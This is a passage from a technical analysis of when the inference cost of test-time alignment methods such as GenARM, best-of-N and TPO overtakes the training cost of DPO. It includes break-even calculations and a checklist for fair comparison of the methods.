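Take a base model with $M$ parameters, a guide with $G$ parameters and $T$ training tokens. DPO needs $6MT$ operations to train the policy and $2MT$ for the reference log-probabilities. A GenARM guide has no reference model, so it needs only $6GT$ operations. During use, the guide adds $2G$ operations per token. The initial saving is gone after

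$$N = \frac{8MT - 6GT}{2G} = T\left(\frac{4M}{G} - 3\right)$$

generated tokens. HH-RLHF has 112,000 training pairs, which come to about 60 million tokens if a prompt and one response together average 270 tokens. With $T$ at 60 million:

| Base model and guide | DPO training | Guide training | Extra per generated token | Saving gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B and 7B | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 60 million tokens |
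| 70B and 7B | 33.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 2.2 billion tokens |

At 300 tokens per answer, these limits are about 200,000 and 7.4 million answers. A busy service could pass the lower limit in a day, while a research group might never reach the higher one. The guide also has to process each prompt, so with longer prompts it takes fewer answers to reach either limit.

LoRA changes the figures only a little. It skips most of the gradient calculations for the frozen weights, which cuts training to about 4 operations per parameter. The limit for equal sizes stays at 60 million tokens, and for the 70-billion-parameter model it falls to 1.7 billion tokens.

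Other methods use up their saving in training compute over DPO sooner. Best-of-16 with the large model and a 7-billion-parameter reward model does so after about 13 million tokens of text delivered to users, or 45,000 answers. LLMdoctor has no saving when the doctor is the same size as the model it guides. Preparing the doctor takes 10 operations per parameter per training token, including 4 to score the token under two instructions, while DPO takes 8.

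Li and colleagues compare 72,840 petaFLOPs (a petaFLOP here is 10¹⁵ operations) for training a 70-billion-parameter model with DPO to 9.3 for TPO, or 0.013% as much. But 9.3 petaFLOPs are enough for only about 66,000 tokens from a model of that size, roughly what TPO needs to write and revise its drafts for one query. At that rate, TPO would have used more compute than DPO training after about 7,800 queries.

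Operation counts leave out practical constraints such as memory and response time. Training a 70-billion-parameter model takes more GPU memory than many groups have, even if they have enough computing time. A guide also takes up memory for as long as the system runs, and waiting for two models at every token can slow responses. But guidance may replace several DPO runs if the developer needs to try different strengths.

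### A checklist for a fair comparison

- Start both methods from the same SFT model and give them the same preference information. If the test-time method uses a strong external reward model, train a DPO model on pairs labelled by that reward model too.
- Give both methods a similar tuning budget, and choose their settings on prompts outside the test set. For DPO, try at least three learning rates and three values of $\beta$, and compare several checkpoints from each run. State whether the run used LoRA or full fine-tuning.
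- Check that the DPO model beats its own starting point. If it doesn't, fix the training before comparing it with anything else.
- Include SFT on the preferred responses and best-of-N as baselines. Also test the new method on top of the DPO model.
- Compare the methods directly on the same prompts, and report a margin of error that reflects the choice of prompts. A 95% margin of 2 points takes about 2,400 prompts.
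- Use a judge that neither guided the generation nor labelled the training pairs. Randomise the order of the answers and have people check a sample of the verdicts.
- Allow enough tokens for nearly every answer to finish. Report average lengths along with raw and length-controlled win rates.
- Test at least one current model, and include long answers and tasks with checkable results. Measure whether either method has damaged abilities the original model had.
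- Time every method, including DPO, on the same hardware. Count the training and tuning costs of both, then work out the total for the amount of text the system will actually generate.
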